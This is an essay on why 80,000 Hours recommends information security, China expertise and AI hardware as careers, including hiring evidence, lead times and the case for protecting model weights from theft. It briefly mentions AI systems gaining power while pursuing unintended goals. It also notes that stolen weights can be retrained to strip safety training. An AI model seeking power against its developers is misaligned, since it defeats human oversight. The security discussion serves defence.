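# Information security, China expertise and AI hardware as longtermist career paths

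## How longtermist career advice came to name specialist paths

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument is that if humanity lasts for many thousands of years, nearly everyone who will ever live is still to come, so anything that affects whether those people exist and how well they live matters a great deal. The view has had most of its practical influence through effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

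80,000 Hours is the movement's best-known source of career advice. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the rough number of hours in a career. The nonprofit's website, podcast, job board and one-to-one calls are free. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reported about 37 full-time-equivalent staff and contractors and $10.4 million in costs for 2024, and around 1,400 advising calls a year.

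According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024), the organisation's largest funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has also argued for particular careers, especially information security. When the two organisations agree about a career, that should count for less than two independent opinions.

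### Why AI comes first

80,000 Hours compares world problems on three things: scale (how much good would solving the problem do?), neglectedness (how few people and resources does it have already?) and tractability, or solvability (how far would extra effort get?). People in effective altruism often write the test as a product in which the middle terms cancel:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more people}} \times \frac{\text{\% more people}}{\text{extra person}}$$

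The three fractions are scale, tractability and neglectedness. One recruit enlarges a field of 100 people by 1% and a field of 10,000 by 0.01%. If scale and tractability are equal, the recruit to the smaller field does a hundred times as much good.

80,000 Hours applies longtermism when it judges the scale of a problem. Its home page, *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future*, puts existential risks at the top because they threaten humanity's entire future as well as people alive today, and because it thinks they get far too little attention for their size. The charity began writing about risks from advanced AI in 2014 and has ranked them first since 2016. It worries partly that AI systems might gain power while pursuing goals their makers did not intend, and partly that people might use such systems to seize power or build weapons.

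The strength of the scale argument is disputed. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the enormous payoffs longtermists claim depend on risk staying low long after the present danger has passed. If humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction every century, forever, it could expect to survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating the risk for this century alone would raise that to five. The gain would still be one century if the constant risk were 5% or 50%. It would be much larger only if risk fell sharply later on.

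Arden Koehler, then the website director of 80,000 Hours, answered this in 2023 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. She accepted that reducing existential risk probably does not have "astronomical" value and so cannot override every other consideration, but she still thought it very valuable. Her position seems reasonable, though it makes the ranking more sensitive to ordinary disagreements about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much one person can do about it.

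People don't need to be longtermists to worry about AI. Some commenters on 80,000 Hours' announcement of its 2025 change of strategy insisted that wanting to avoid being killed by an AI system in the near future takes no special philosophy. Others replied that this is a reason to care about AI but doesn't show that it should come first, because they thought work on factory farming looks more cost-effective on near-term benefits alone. The second group's argument is stronger when applied to career rankings, which have to compare AI with other causes.

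### What a priority path is, and who decides

In September 2018, 80,000 Hours published a list of ten "priority paths", careers that it thought could let the right person do an especially large amount of good. It warned that all ten were extremely competitive, but said they were worth testing for anyone with a chance of being a good fit. The advice therefore depends on how well suited someone is to the work, and an average entrant might achieve very little.

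The same post gave readers a method for drawing up their own shortlist. They were to choose two to four global problems, identify the bottlenecks in each, and look for careers that relieve them. They were then to favour the careers they would be good at and estimate the impact of the best options in numbers. Identifying bottlenecks can lead readers to narrow specialisms, since a field with money and plenty of generalists can still be stuck because nobody in it knows how chip factories work or can read a Chinese policy document.

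80,000 Hours made its own list less systematically. Koehler said she surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, and she also described a good deal of internal discussion. One "point person" decides, without a vote or a formula for combining the answers. In 2023 that was Koehler, who acknowledged that her views could be expected to have an outsized influence, though she aimed for a list the whole organisation could stand behind. She treated the previous list as a prior, a starting estimate that new evidence has to shift.

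Earlier versions of the site gave world problems numerical scores. The staff stopped doing this because the estimates did not drive their views and made the ranking look more precise than it was. A commenter called Vasco pointed out that the old scoring added the logarithms of the three factors, which is equivalent to the product above, and suggested building a new model from whatever did drive the staff's views. Koehler was unsure that this should be a high priority for a research staff of two.

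80,000 Hours also ranks a career path lower, or does not write about it at all, if hardly anyone can follow it. Koehler's extreme example was becoming president of the United States, which might well be worth attempting for someone but not worth covering on the website. She wanted careers that "at least a healthy handful of readers" could reach. The list therefore mixes how good a career is with how useful an article about it would be to the site's readers. Information security, China and AI hardware are narrow subjects, but each has enough jobs to pass Koehler's test.

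In the discussion, a commenter called Guy asked how 80,000 Hours weighs shared longtermist values against expertise in the fields it recommends when choosing advisers. Vasco added that the six outside advisers then named on its website all had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism. Koehler replied that there were many more advisers than those six, and that she looked for people with both qualities but had no formal approach. She said the usual difficulty was finding credible experts who would give their time, and that people who shared the organisation's values tended to be keener to help. The importance of values also depended on the subject, she said, and for an article on becoming a great software engineer, only the engineering credentials mattered.

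Her answer candidly describes the bias but does little to remove it. If the people who volunteer already share the premise, their agreement about which careers matter partly reflects that premise. Ranking careers also differs from the software example, because placing information security above journalism requires judging both what security staff can accomplish and how much a stolen AI model would matter. A working security engineer may have a firm opinion on only the first of these. 80,000 Hours does not publish the surveys, so outsiders cannot see whether the domain experts and the generalists disagreed.

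### From one specialism to three

The three paths reached the list at very different speeds.

| Date | China | Information security | AI hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2018 | First guide; "China specialists" becomes a recommended path | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| September 2018 | One of the ten priority paths | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| June 2019 | | Open Philanthropy staff publish a case for it | |
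| June 2020 | | Idea "beyond" the priority paths | Idea "beyond" the priority paths |
| 2022 | Review of a narrower path: AI safety and governance | | |
| January 2023 | | Full career review | |
| April 2023 | | Becomes a priority path | |
| September 2023 | | | Full career review; promotion at about this time |
| December 2023 | Priority path | Priority path | Priority path |
| June to September 2026 | "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent" | "Recommended for those with security experience" | "Recommended" |

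The *EA Newsletter* of 6 March 2018 had already reported China expertise as a new recommendation. It described people who would combine knowledge of China with effective altruism and then work on AI strategy, biological risks or factory farming. Of the ten paths in September, it was the only one based on knowledge of a country. Over the next few years the path narrowed towards AI, as reflected in the title of 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths* (2022).

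Information security took longer to be named as a path. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), Open Philanthropy staff argued that security expertise might be crucial to reducing global catastrophic risks (GCRs) from AI and biotechnology, and said they had struggled to hire for it. A year later, 80,000 Hours included both security and AI hardware in *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths*. It drew up the list by asking six advisers which careers more people should explore, and leaned towards including any suggestion that came up twice.

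It said security might be as promising for many people as the priority paths, but nobody there had spent much time investigating how to succeed in it. It also said it had not looked into hardware much and was unsure which approaches had merit. Neither field had been assessed and rejected. Because there were so few researchers and the new list started from the old one, a path could stay off for years simply because nobody had studied it. A career's absence from the list in those years was therefore weak evidence against it.

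The investigation of information security came out in January 2023 (*EA organization updates January 2023*). In April, 80,000 Hours announced that it was making the field a priority path in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023). Its main reasons were that thieves could obtain AI models or instructions for making a virus, and that AI companies had told 80,000 Hours that hiring was difficult.

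Hardware's promotion is harder to date. In her 2023 account Koehler mentioned an earlier announcement but did not date it. The topic archive of 80,000 Hours has an entry for the hardware review in October 2021 but gives September 2023 as the date of first publication, which suggests that a full article replaced a short early page. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports that its researcher Erich Grunewald wrote that article as a contractor. The promotion most likely came with the full review, as it had with security. It cannot have come much later, because a question on the forecasting site Manifold, *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact* (2024), lists the eleven priority paths in place since December 2023, and all three specialisms are among them.

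80,000 Hours notes how much research lies behind each of its 2026 ratings. *AI security*, which it rewrote that year, rests on an in-depth investigation. *AI hardware* rests on a medium-depth one, and in July 2026 it still used GPT-4, a model from 2023, as its example of the frontier. *China-related AI safety and governance* rests on a shallow one. The specialism that has been on the list longest therefore has the least research behind its current rating, and it also has the most guarded recommendation. An old list that serves as a prior would tend to produce a pattern like this, since a path already on it does not need a fresh investigation to stay.

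### The turn to artificial general intelligence

80,000 Hours decided in early 2025 to focus its proactive effort on one problem, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. Its announcement gave three main reasons. AGI by 2030 had come to look plausible, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years before. Laws and norms for AGI were not yet in place, so there was still a chance to influence them. And the organisation had too few researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else. It supported the 2030 date with the combined forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, an analysis of the limits on AI scaling by the research group Epoch, and the views of insiders at AI companies, who know the technology well but also have reasons to promote it.

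Older articles on other subjects stayed online with less prominence. New ones had to qualify based on how much the work would help make AI go better. The job board still listed other roles, but they had to meet a higher bar.

One critic, a commenter called Zach, worked on AI full-time and was mostly persuaded of longtermism. He argued that an organisation that draws people in through a general wish to do good should not commit entirely to one cause, and that shorter timelines did not by themselves strengthen the case for AGI as an existential risk. He also cited a survey in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they would not have joined if it had not focused on their top cause. 80,000 Hours itself called the decision a bet. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the organisation, granted that the move might put off part of the audience, rest on a misjudgement of the risk,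 or damage the wider community over time, but she still wanted organisations to act on what they believed.

The change mostly helped the three specialisms, since each was already about AI or could easily become so. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours listed "AI-focused career paths" separately from "other top paths", and three of its five AI entries were information security, AI hardware and China. In 2023 its case for the security path had covered biological laboratories as well as AI companies, but the 2026 rewrite is about AI systems throughout.

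The three specialisms later lost their prominence. By June 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* offered 24 guides, up from eleven priority paths. Part of the growth came from splitting the single entry for AI governance and policy into technical governance, policy and strategy research, and work in the US government. Six of the 24 were marked "Key bottleneck": AI safety fieldbuilding, grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, scaling organisations and technical governance. None of the three specialisms had the mark, which seems inconsistent with the charity's *AI security*, which describes that field as short of people throughout. Although the charity now concentrates on AGI, it still marks pandemic prevention as a key bottleneck and lists nuclear weapons, journalism and diplomacy.

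The larger effect may be on who the advice is for. Todd argued in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that AI could take over AI research and development within a few years, and that this changes what people should do with their careers. On that view, a specialism that takes years to learn is hard to recommend. The 2023 security announcement asked newcomers for "some technical knack". Its 2026 successor is aimed first at people with professional security experience, on the grounds that they can learn what they need about AI far faster than an AI specialist can learn security. *AI hardware* has changed less. It favours people who already have the expertise, but it is still "pretty comfortable" with suitable beginners starting now, and a student who began a four-year engineering degree in autumn 2026 would finish in 2030.

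## When a small specialist field is worth recommending

Whether 2030 is too late for a new hardware engineer depends on an argument that all three paths share. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser made most of it for security in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, and it carries over to China and hardware with little change. It has five premises:

1. A particular skill is a bottleneck. Work that would reduce catastrophic risk is waiting for people who have it.
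2. The ordinary labour market will not supply the skill in the form the work needs.
3. People who worry about the risk will do the work better than equally skilled people who don't, or will accept jobs that others refuse.
4. They can finish training before the need passes.
5. Those who train and never find such a job will still have a good career.

If the first three premises are true, the world would be better off with more of these specialists. That isn't enough to justify recommending the career, because most people who read about a narrow career never get a job in it. The last two premises are needed to show that trying is still sensible.

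### Why a post stays empty

A talent gap exists when useful work goes undone for lack of suitable people rather than lack of money. 80,000 Hours took up the idea in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), partly as a counterweight to "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate. The phrase "talent gap" caused confusion because it sounded as if any able person could help.

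80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* explains that fields run short of specific skills, such as the ability to run a nonprofit of under 50 people. The more specific the profile, the harder it is to hire for, which is often why the gap exists. So a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help to fill it, which matters a good deal for fields as narrow as chip design or Chinese AI policy.

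People often confuse talent gaps with three other things. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the job about as well. Lead time is the number of years between starting to train for a specialism and being useful in it. Absorptive capacity is the number of new people an organisation or field can put to good use in a given period, which depends heavily on how many experienced managers it has.

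Suppose an AI company has a security job to fill. If nobody credible applies, there is a talent gap. If two equally good people apply, each is replaceable because the company could hire the other. If good people apply but nobody has time to supervise a new colleague, the company lacks absorptive capacity, and another applicant would not help. If the only promising candidates are still at university, the problem is lead time.

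A backlog of work doesn't show which of these is the cause. Benjamin Todd told Qureshi in May 2026 that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. He gave this as an example of what donations could achieve. But the backlog could also come from a shortage of qualified researchers, or of people to manage them, in which case money would help only slowly.

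### What employers said, and what applicants made of it

80,000 Hours began surveying employers in August 2016, when it asked 16 organisations about their hiring needs for *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). The results that people argued about came from its later survey, *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), in which 37 leaders answered at least some of the questions, most of them in June 2018. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated how much a lack of talent held their organisations back at 2.8, and a lack of funding at 1.5. They also estimated how much money would compensate for a typical recent hire stopping work for three years. The median answer was $3 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one.

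The survey asked for the dollar value of a specialist in only one of the three fields, China. It described a highly capable person, worried about catastrophic risks, who spoke Chinese well, had lived in China for two years and was about to start a master's degree in public policy there. The median respondent thought Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay $1 million to add this person to the community. But only 18 people answered, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were $70,000 and $5.9 million, so the median is weak evidence of what such a person is worth. The survey's table of 23 skills has no row for information security or hardware.

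If a recent hire was worth millions, it seemed strange that the organisations were growing slowly and turning away people who seemed qualified. 80,000 Hours staff offered an explanation in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018). The survey's figures were for people the organisations had already found, trained and come to trust. Repeating this for a new hire takes resources, mostly senior staff time, and the person may not work out. Most of the organisations had fewer than 30 people and could take on only a few at a time. With a fixed number of openings, a manager can place a very high value on getting a slightly better person and still reject many good candidates.

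Some applicants had already come to doubt the talk of shortages. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) describes how its pseudonymous writer, a medical graduate, applied for 20 positions in longtermism and movement-building within a year and got none. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The writer had eight peer-reviewed publications and had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students, and knew several others with similar records who had also been rejected every time.

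The dispute resumed under *A naive analysis on if EA is talent constrained* (2020), where a member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that the number of applicants was little guide to whether there was a shortage, since the best applicants may be far better than the rest. The critic cited Open Philanthropy's recruitment of generalist researchers, in which more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés but the organisation lacked the capacity to use them. The critic said that a possible difference in quality was not evidence without at least one hiring round that showed it. The critic did accept the claim of a shortage in AI policy in the US government, where one new Defense Department centre reportedly wanted up to 200 people.

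Both sides had a point, and one commenter on the 2018 explanation had already suggested how to reconcile them. Longtermist organisations would take nearly everyone who could run a research group or who had a strong record in a subject. Such people add little to managers' workload and often reduce it. Junior posts have broader requirements and need close supervision, so there will never be enough for all the able people who want them. The commenter worried about a 23-year-old consultant who hears that the movement needs good people, gives up a promising career and ends up applying for jobs again and again.

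Later surveys used better questions. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 leaders of effective altruist organisations separately estimated the value of getting their first choice instead of their second and the value of filling the post at all. For junior hires, the averages were $88,737 for getting the first choice and $272,222 for filling the post. For senior hires, they were $455,278 and $1.45 million. Respondents found these questions hard and the sums depend on guesswork, so the proportions are more useful. Subtracting the first figure from the second implies that, at both levels, the runner-up would deliver about two-thirds of the value of the first choice.

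Evidence about the specialisms is thinner. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that Mandarin speakers were among the hardest people for AI safety employers to hire, along with chiefs of staff, people with policy experience and Europeans who understood AI. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) counts the skill labels on three years of AI postings from 80,000 Hours' job board. Information security appears on 18.7% of the postings, and on 48.7% of the 645 from AI companies.

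Employers clearly want security people, but job postings don't show that they struggle to find them, and the board lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours already considers important. It has no label for hardware or China. The main support for hardware is the judgement of 80,000 Hours, which in 2026 listed hardware, verification and infrastructure security among the areas of AI security with the most acute demand. The case for a bottleneck is therefore strongest for security, plausible for Chinese speakers who also understand AI, and based mostly on expert opinion for hardware.

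### Why employers can't simply hire them

An employer who can't find a security engineer may just be offering too little money. Vipul Naik has suggested this about organisations that call themselves talent-constrained, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*.

80,000 Hours thinks organisations should seriously consider raising pay but doubts that this would solve the problem. Suppose an organisation has ten equally paid staff and must offer 10% more to attract an eleventh. If it has to give everyone the same rise to be fair, the hire costs 2.1 times the old salary, with 1.1 going to the new person and 0.1 to each of the other ten. Many candidates also care about things other than money, so a large rise may attract few of them.

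That explains the caution of a small nonprofit better than it explains a shortage at a rich AI company. A company with billions of dollars can pay double for a scarce engineer. 80,000 Hours reports that frontier companies pay a lot and that even nonprofits can often match what security people earn elsewhere. High pay will draw people into the field over time, even without career advice.

The better reply concerns the kind of work. Someone commenting on *Information security careers for GCR reduction* had hired security consultants and found it no harder than other hiring. The commenter guessed that anyone could get expert help with an unusual cloud system for perhaps $200 an hour. One of its two writers answered that they instead needed people who could work out how a hostile state might attack a small research group, design a partly custom defence and persuade busy researchers to use it.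 Open Philanthropy had been unable to fill its own position, which spread this work over several grantees, matched no standard job title and would have done less for a security career than running a large team at a technology company.

The market probably supplies ordinary security engineering to anyone who pays for it, but it is worse at filling unusual jobs that mainly benefit the public. By the same reasoning, it should be worst at supplying work that has almost no buyers, such as checking whether a government is keeping to an agreement about AI. The case for special recruitment is weaker for a standard engineering post at a chip company.

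It is harder to show that concern about catastrophe makes someone better at the job. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected people with this concern to focus more on state attackers and problems specific to advanced AI, and to have more practice making explicit forecasts, but nobody had yet hired the people they were describing.

The surveys offer little support for it. Leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey said they hired mostly for general mental ability, judgement and fit with the team, and showed less interest in whether a candidate was involved in effective altruism. Of the statements about AI safety in Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, respondents agreed most strongly that the field should include many more people from outside effective altruism.

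The second half of the premise, that motivated people will take jobs others refuse, is more plausible, and it doesn't assume they have any special insight. Someone who believes a stolen AI model could cause a disaster has a reason to accept an obscure post with an uncertain future, while an equally able colleague without that belief will probably choose the better-known employer.

### A worked example

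Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people read an article recommending a specialism, ten try it, three qualify, and on average 1.5 find a relevant post. The others who qualify may live in the wrong country or be unable to get a security clearance.

The value they add can be counted in years of a good specialist's work. Let *n* be the number of people who find a post, *T* the years they spend in it, *d* the years for which it would otherwise have stood empty, and *r* the quality of the eventual replacement as a fraction of theirs. Then

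$$V = n\,[\,d + (T - d)(1 - r)\,]$$

For as long as the post would otherwise have been empty, all of the recruit's work is a gain. Once someone else would have filled it, only the difference between the recruit's work and the replacement's counts. An *r* of 0.7 is close to what employers told Rethink Priorities about their runners-up.

| Without the 1.5 recruits | Value added over two years | Value added over five years |
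| --- | --- | --- |
| A replacement starts at once and does 70% as well | 0.9 years | 2.25 years |
| The post stays empty for two years, then the same replacement starts | 3 years | 4.35 years |

The recruits are more than three times as valuable over two years, and about twice as valuable over five, if their posts would otherwise have stayed empty. So it matters a lot whether an employer is short of candidates or merely hopes for a better one.

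The table leaves out the time people spend trying to enter the field. If ten people each spend a year trying, the article's recommendation takes up ten years of their time and produces at most 4.35 years of specialist work. A year of that work has to be worth at least 2.3 times as much as a year of whatever the ten would otherwise have done, or 4.4 times if a replacement was available. The true threshold is raised by what the successful recruits would have achieved in other careers, and lowered if the training is useful to those who fail. Fallback careers therefore affect the calculation as well as the people concerned.

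The first row may understate a recruit's contribution. When a recruit displaces a runner-up, the runner-up is free to do something else. If that work is nearly as useful, the recruit has in effect added almost a whole specialist to the field. If the runner-up spends the next year applying for jobs, the gain stays at 30%. The first outcome is more likely in a field with few qualified people and many openings, and the second in a crowded field. The expertise a job requires also matters. One participant in the discussion of *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* argued that most jobs in effective altruism rely on soft skills and that most applicants could do them well enough. That may be true of fundraising or marketing, but it is much less likely to be true of securing a data centre against a foreign intelligence service.

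Now suppose the article leads ten times as many people to train, so that 100 train and 30 qualify, in a field with 15 posts in total. Fifty trainees would produce about 15 qualified people, enough to fill every post, so the other 50 only give employers a wider choice. If that choice improves the work by 10%, the second 50 add the equivalent of 1.5 specialists, compared with 15 from the first 50 if the posts would otherwise have been empty.

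In both versions, 85% of the people who train never get a relevant post. A trainee who looks only at the chance of success therefore cannot tell whether the field has a severe shortage of people or already has twice as many as it can use, so advisers have to track the total number of people.

Some people had advised against a security career because there might be too few important jobs. One of the 2019 post's two writers replied in a comment that overcrowding was unlikely, because few people worry about catastrophic risks and few of those suit security work. That was a sensible answer for a small movement, but it has become less reassuring as AI has grown into a mainstream concern. It also didn't address the possibility that the jobs exist but nobody has time to supervise the people in them.

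### Newcomers or experienced specialists

The easiest way to shorten lead time is to recruit people who already have the skill. A commenter on the 2019 security post suggested that it might be worth persuading some experienced security people to care about catastrophic risks, because good security people seemed to have a distinctive way of thinking that was hard to acquire by choosing a security career. 80,000 Hours has since come to much the same view. It prefers experienced recruits and adds that AI specialists lack the time to learn to think like an attacker.

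The 2018 survey gives a rough idea of how much the delay could matter. The median respondent would wait two years to get two good hires instead of one now, which implies that the value of a hire falls by a factor of 1.41 for every year of delay. At that rate, a newcomer who needs four years of training is worth about a quarter as much as an equally good specialist who can start today. 80,000 Hours warned against relying on the figure, because the question was confusing and people answered it quickly. Even at half that discount rate, the newcomer would be worth about half as much as the specialist.

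Experienced people also relieve the shortage of supervisors. MATS Research, which runs a training fellowship for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior people to mentor them. Organisations that lacked the capacity to train anyone had become extremely selective and mostly wanted people who could work alone from the start. A senior recruit can do that and then take on two or three juniors, whereas a junior recruit takes up some of the supervisors' already scarce time.

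The wider security industry seems to have the same imbalance. A workforce survey covered by the trade publication Techitup Middle East found that 27% of organisations considered roles for experts with over 15 years' experience the hardest to fill, against 4% for entry-level roles. This makes experienced recruits more valuable, but other employers are short of them too. When an expert leaves a hospital or a power company for an AI project, the old employer may wait months for a replacement, so the net gain to the world is smaller than the gain to the project.

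Experts may also refuse to come. The commenter who wanted to persuade them added that many of the security people they knew thought effective altruists were wrong about catastrophic risks. Short-term funding also makes the jobs less attractive. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* points out that nonprofits often depend on grants lasting a year or less, which suits a recent graduate much better than someone with children and a mortgage. It suggests at least two years of secure funding, roughly what start-ups raise when they want to attract such people.

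The general argument's premises about motivation and timing are hard to satisfy with the same recruit. The people most motivated by catastrophic risk tend to be young and need years of training, while those who already have the skill mostly work for other reasons. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of three years of evidence on hiring, describes employers who need operations managers with both experience and commitment to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors and uncommitted seniors. That description fits the three specialisms at least as well.

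If it's necessary to compromise on either expertise or motivation, it should probably be motivation. An experienced engineer can read the main arguments about AI risk in a few weeks, whereas a graduate, however committed, would need much longer to learn chip design. Posts that need no unusual commitment can also go to people who never accept those arguments.

Newcomers are still useful, because every senior specialist starts as a junior and a field that recruits only from outside relies on others to train people. The 2026 review projects that AI safety research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in the year, though many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It found very few programmes that develop people for AI security. A newcomer to security therefore has less competition from fellow trainees than a newcomer to AI research, but also less help. It makes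 sense to bring in enough senior people to supervise first, and then to take on juniors as fast as those people can train them.

### When there is less time and AI does more of the work

Todd's 2026 advice starts from the possibility that all of this is too slow. He reported that some of the forecasters he trusted most saw about a 10% chance that AI research would be automated that year. Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Todd said that once this happened, AI might make five years of progress in one year.

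Automated research wouldn't necessarily end the need for these specialists. Valuable models would still need protection from theft, and the United States and China would have more reason to talk. But decisions about security and international agreements might be made before a newcomer was ready to influence them.

Todd described three scenarios to Qureshi, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that the right plan depends partly on a person's career stage. A new graduate gives up less by preparing for the slower scenarios than a senior official does, because the graduate has very little influence now, while the official has influence that may not last. This is the best remaining defence of long training, and it works as long as the slower scenarios are reasonably likely and enough people are preparing for the faster ones.

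For everyone else, Todd recommends changing direction within months by reading the essential material, taking a short course, asking people at the target organisations what would make a strong candidate, applying widely and producing a piece of work to show those organisations. He thinks it is very possible to move into operations, communications or policy this way within a couple of months, without a background in AI.

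MATS Research's interviews make Todd's timetable look optimistic. Employers who won't hire anyone needing supervision are unlikely to want someone with two months' preparation. For governance posts, interviewees said candidates mainly lacked direct experience of government, much of which people can't get from reading. Todd's survey with Barnes is more encouraging, though it too assumes some experience. It found that one to three years of policy work was plenty, and that people with a few years in another useful skill could often learn enough about AI from a course or fellowship.

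These accounts can be reconciled, because adding knowledge of AI to an existing skill takes months, while acquiring the skill takes years. Todd's advice therefore applies to a network security engineer, a chip designer or a diplomat with good Mandarin, but is of little use to a history student who wants to become one of these.

A bottleneck can close while people are still training for it. In 2016 the organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed had significant demand for web developers, but two years later nobody in its sample chose web development as something the movement as a whole would need more of. Automation could close a gap even faster. Finding security bugs used to be skilled human work, but according to 80,000 Hours, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more of them in their first month with Mythos, a model from Anthropic, than in the whole previous year. According to the 2026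 review of hiring evidence, the value of new security training programmes would therefore depend on how models like Mythos changed the profession, and someone should produce a good forecast of this.

The fallback career is also less secure than it was in 2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser could reassure readers that a security expert who missed the most important jobs would still be in a lucrative profession. Todd thinks that automating part of a job often raises pay and employment in it, at least at first. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on the images that AI can read, and he puts their average pay in the United States at around $500,000 a year. Cash machines halved the staff a bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open. The number of bank tellers then rose for 20 years and fell only when customers could bank by phone.

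That pattern is good news for people who already have a profession, but such averages are less useful for judging whether a beginner can get in. Employers in the MATS Research interviews found senior engineers far more effective with AI tools because they could recognise and correct bad code, while juniors often accepted what the model produced. These employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. A student who starts a security or engineering degree now could graduate to find that the profession hires few beginners, even while paying experienced people better than ever.

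Todd suggests choosing skills that AI will find hard to automate completely, that make AI systems more useful, or that produce something society would buy much more of if it were cheaper. A broad grounding in security or chip engineering could meet all three conditions, but it takes a long time to acquire. 80,000 Hours now suggests that beginners in AI security quickly become experts in one subfield, such as a particular method of verifying what hardware is doing. This improves their chances of being useful soon enough, but if they never get a specialist job, they will have a skill that few ordinary employers want.

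## Information security: preventing the theft of AI systems

Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted more security specialists mainly because they expected governments to try to steal advanced AI. Their case in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* goes roughly like this:

1. As AI systems become more capable, states and other well-funded attackers will try harder to steal them from the leading projects.
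2. Some of these attacks will succeed unless highly skilled and experienced security teams stop them.
3. The thief may be malicious or just careless, so theft makes it more likely that such a group is the first to deploy very powerful AI.
4. The threat of theft also makes races between developers worse, because a leader that expects to lose its technology has less reason to spend time on safety.
5. So someone who does the security job better than the person who would otherwise have had it, or who understands the dangers better, makes a catastrophe less likely.

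The threat of theft can affect a race between AI companies even if nobody steals anything. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to test a new model for six months before releasing it. It can do that and still be first. But if it expects the rival to copy the finished model after one month and have it running a month later, its lead shrinks to two months, and six months of testing would put it four months behind. Security that delayed the theft by five months would let the company finish its tests and still be first. This only helps if the company wants to use the time for testing, and a company in a hurry might build the next model instead.

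Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, says in an extract in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that whoever has a model's weights can train the model further and remove whatever training made it safe. If that's right, a company's other safety work protects the world only as long as its security holds. Karnofsky also says that almost every story he knows of in which the future goes well includes keeping the weights away from people who would misuse them.

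Zabel and Muehlhauser also listed several other uses for security expertise, of which they knew most about biosecurity. Someone who studies defences against dangerous pathogens may record a weakness in order to fix it, and an attacker who reads the notes could exploit it. Such worries were already making it harder for Open Philanthropy and its grantees to study important parts of the problem. Zabel and Muehlhauser also believed that some states were running biological weapons programmes, and states are the attackers most capable of sophisticated hacking.

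Researchers also made more speculative suggestions. Some thought that the "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail or be abused, would help with aligning AI. Others expected AI to transform hacking before it transformed much else, and wanted people who could study this. Cryptography might also let an AI developer prove claims about its conduct without revealing its secrets. For example, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a company might use one to show how it was using its computing power without sharing the model.

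### A very expensive file

Model weights are an odd thing to have to protect, because they cost so much to produce and are so easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up

$$10^{12}\ \text{parameters} \times 1\ \text{byte per parameter} = 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 1\ \text{terabyte}$$

A one-terabyte model file fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about two and a quarter hours. If the model cost $1 billion to train (a round number for illustration), that is $1,000 per megabyte.

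In a 2022 interview with Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, 80,000 Hours already noted that a cutting-edge model could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train yet take up only a few gigabytes. Models that small could run on a laptop. A thief who takes a trillion-parameter model today needs serious hardware to run it, and far more to run it for many users. But the thief doesn't need to repeat the training, whereas someone who steals the plans for a jet engine still has to learn how to build one.

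The model has to sit on machines that answer customers over the internet, so the company can't keep the file offline. But because the model is one large file, the company can keep few copies and monitor the traffic leaving the machines that hold them. If it could limit unexplained outgoing data to ten gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte would take 100 days, and someone might notice the theft before it was complete.

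Knowledge about how to build models is much harder to contain than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways of stealing the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems, and notes that some of this knowledge can pass to a rival in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead when staff talk or change jobs. But a rival that learns the techniques must still pay for its own training run, so stolen weights are the more immediate danger.

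### The search that failed

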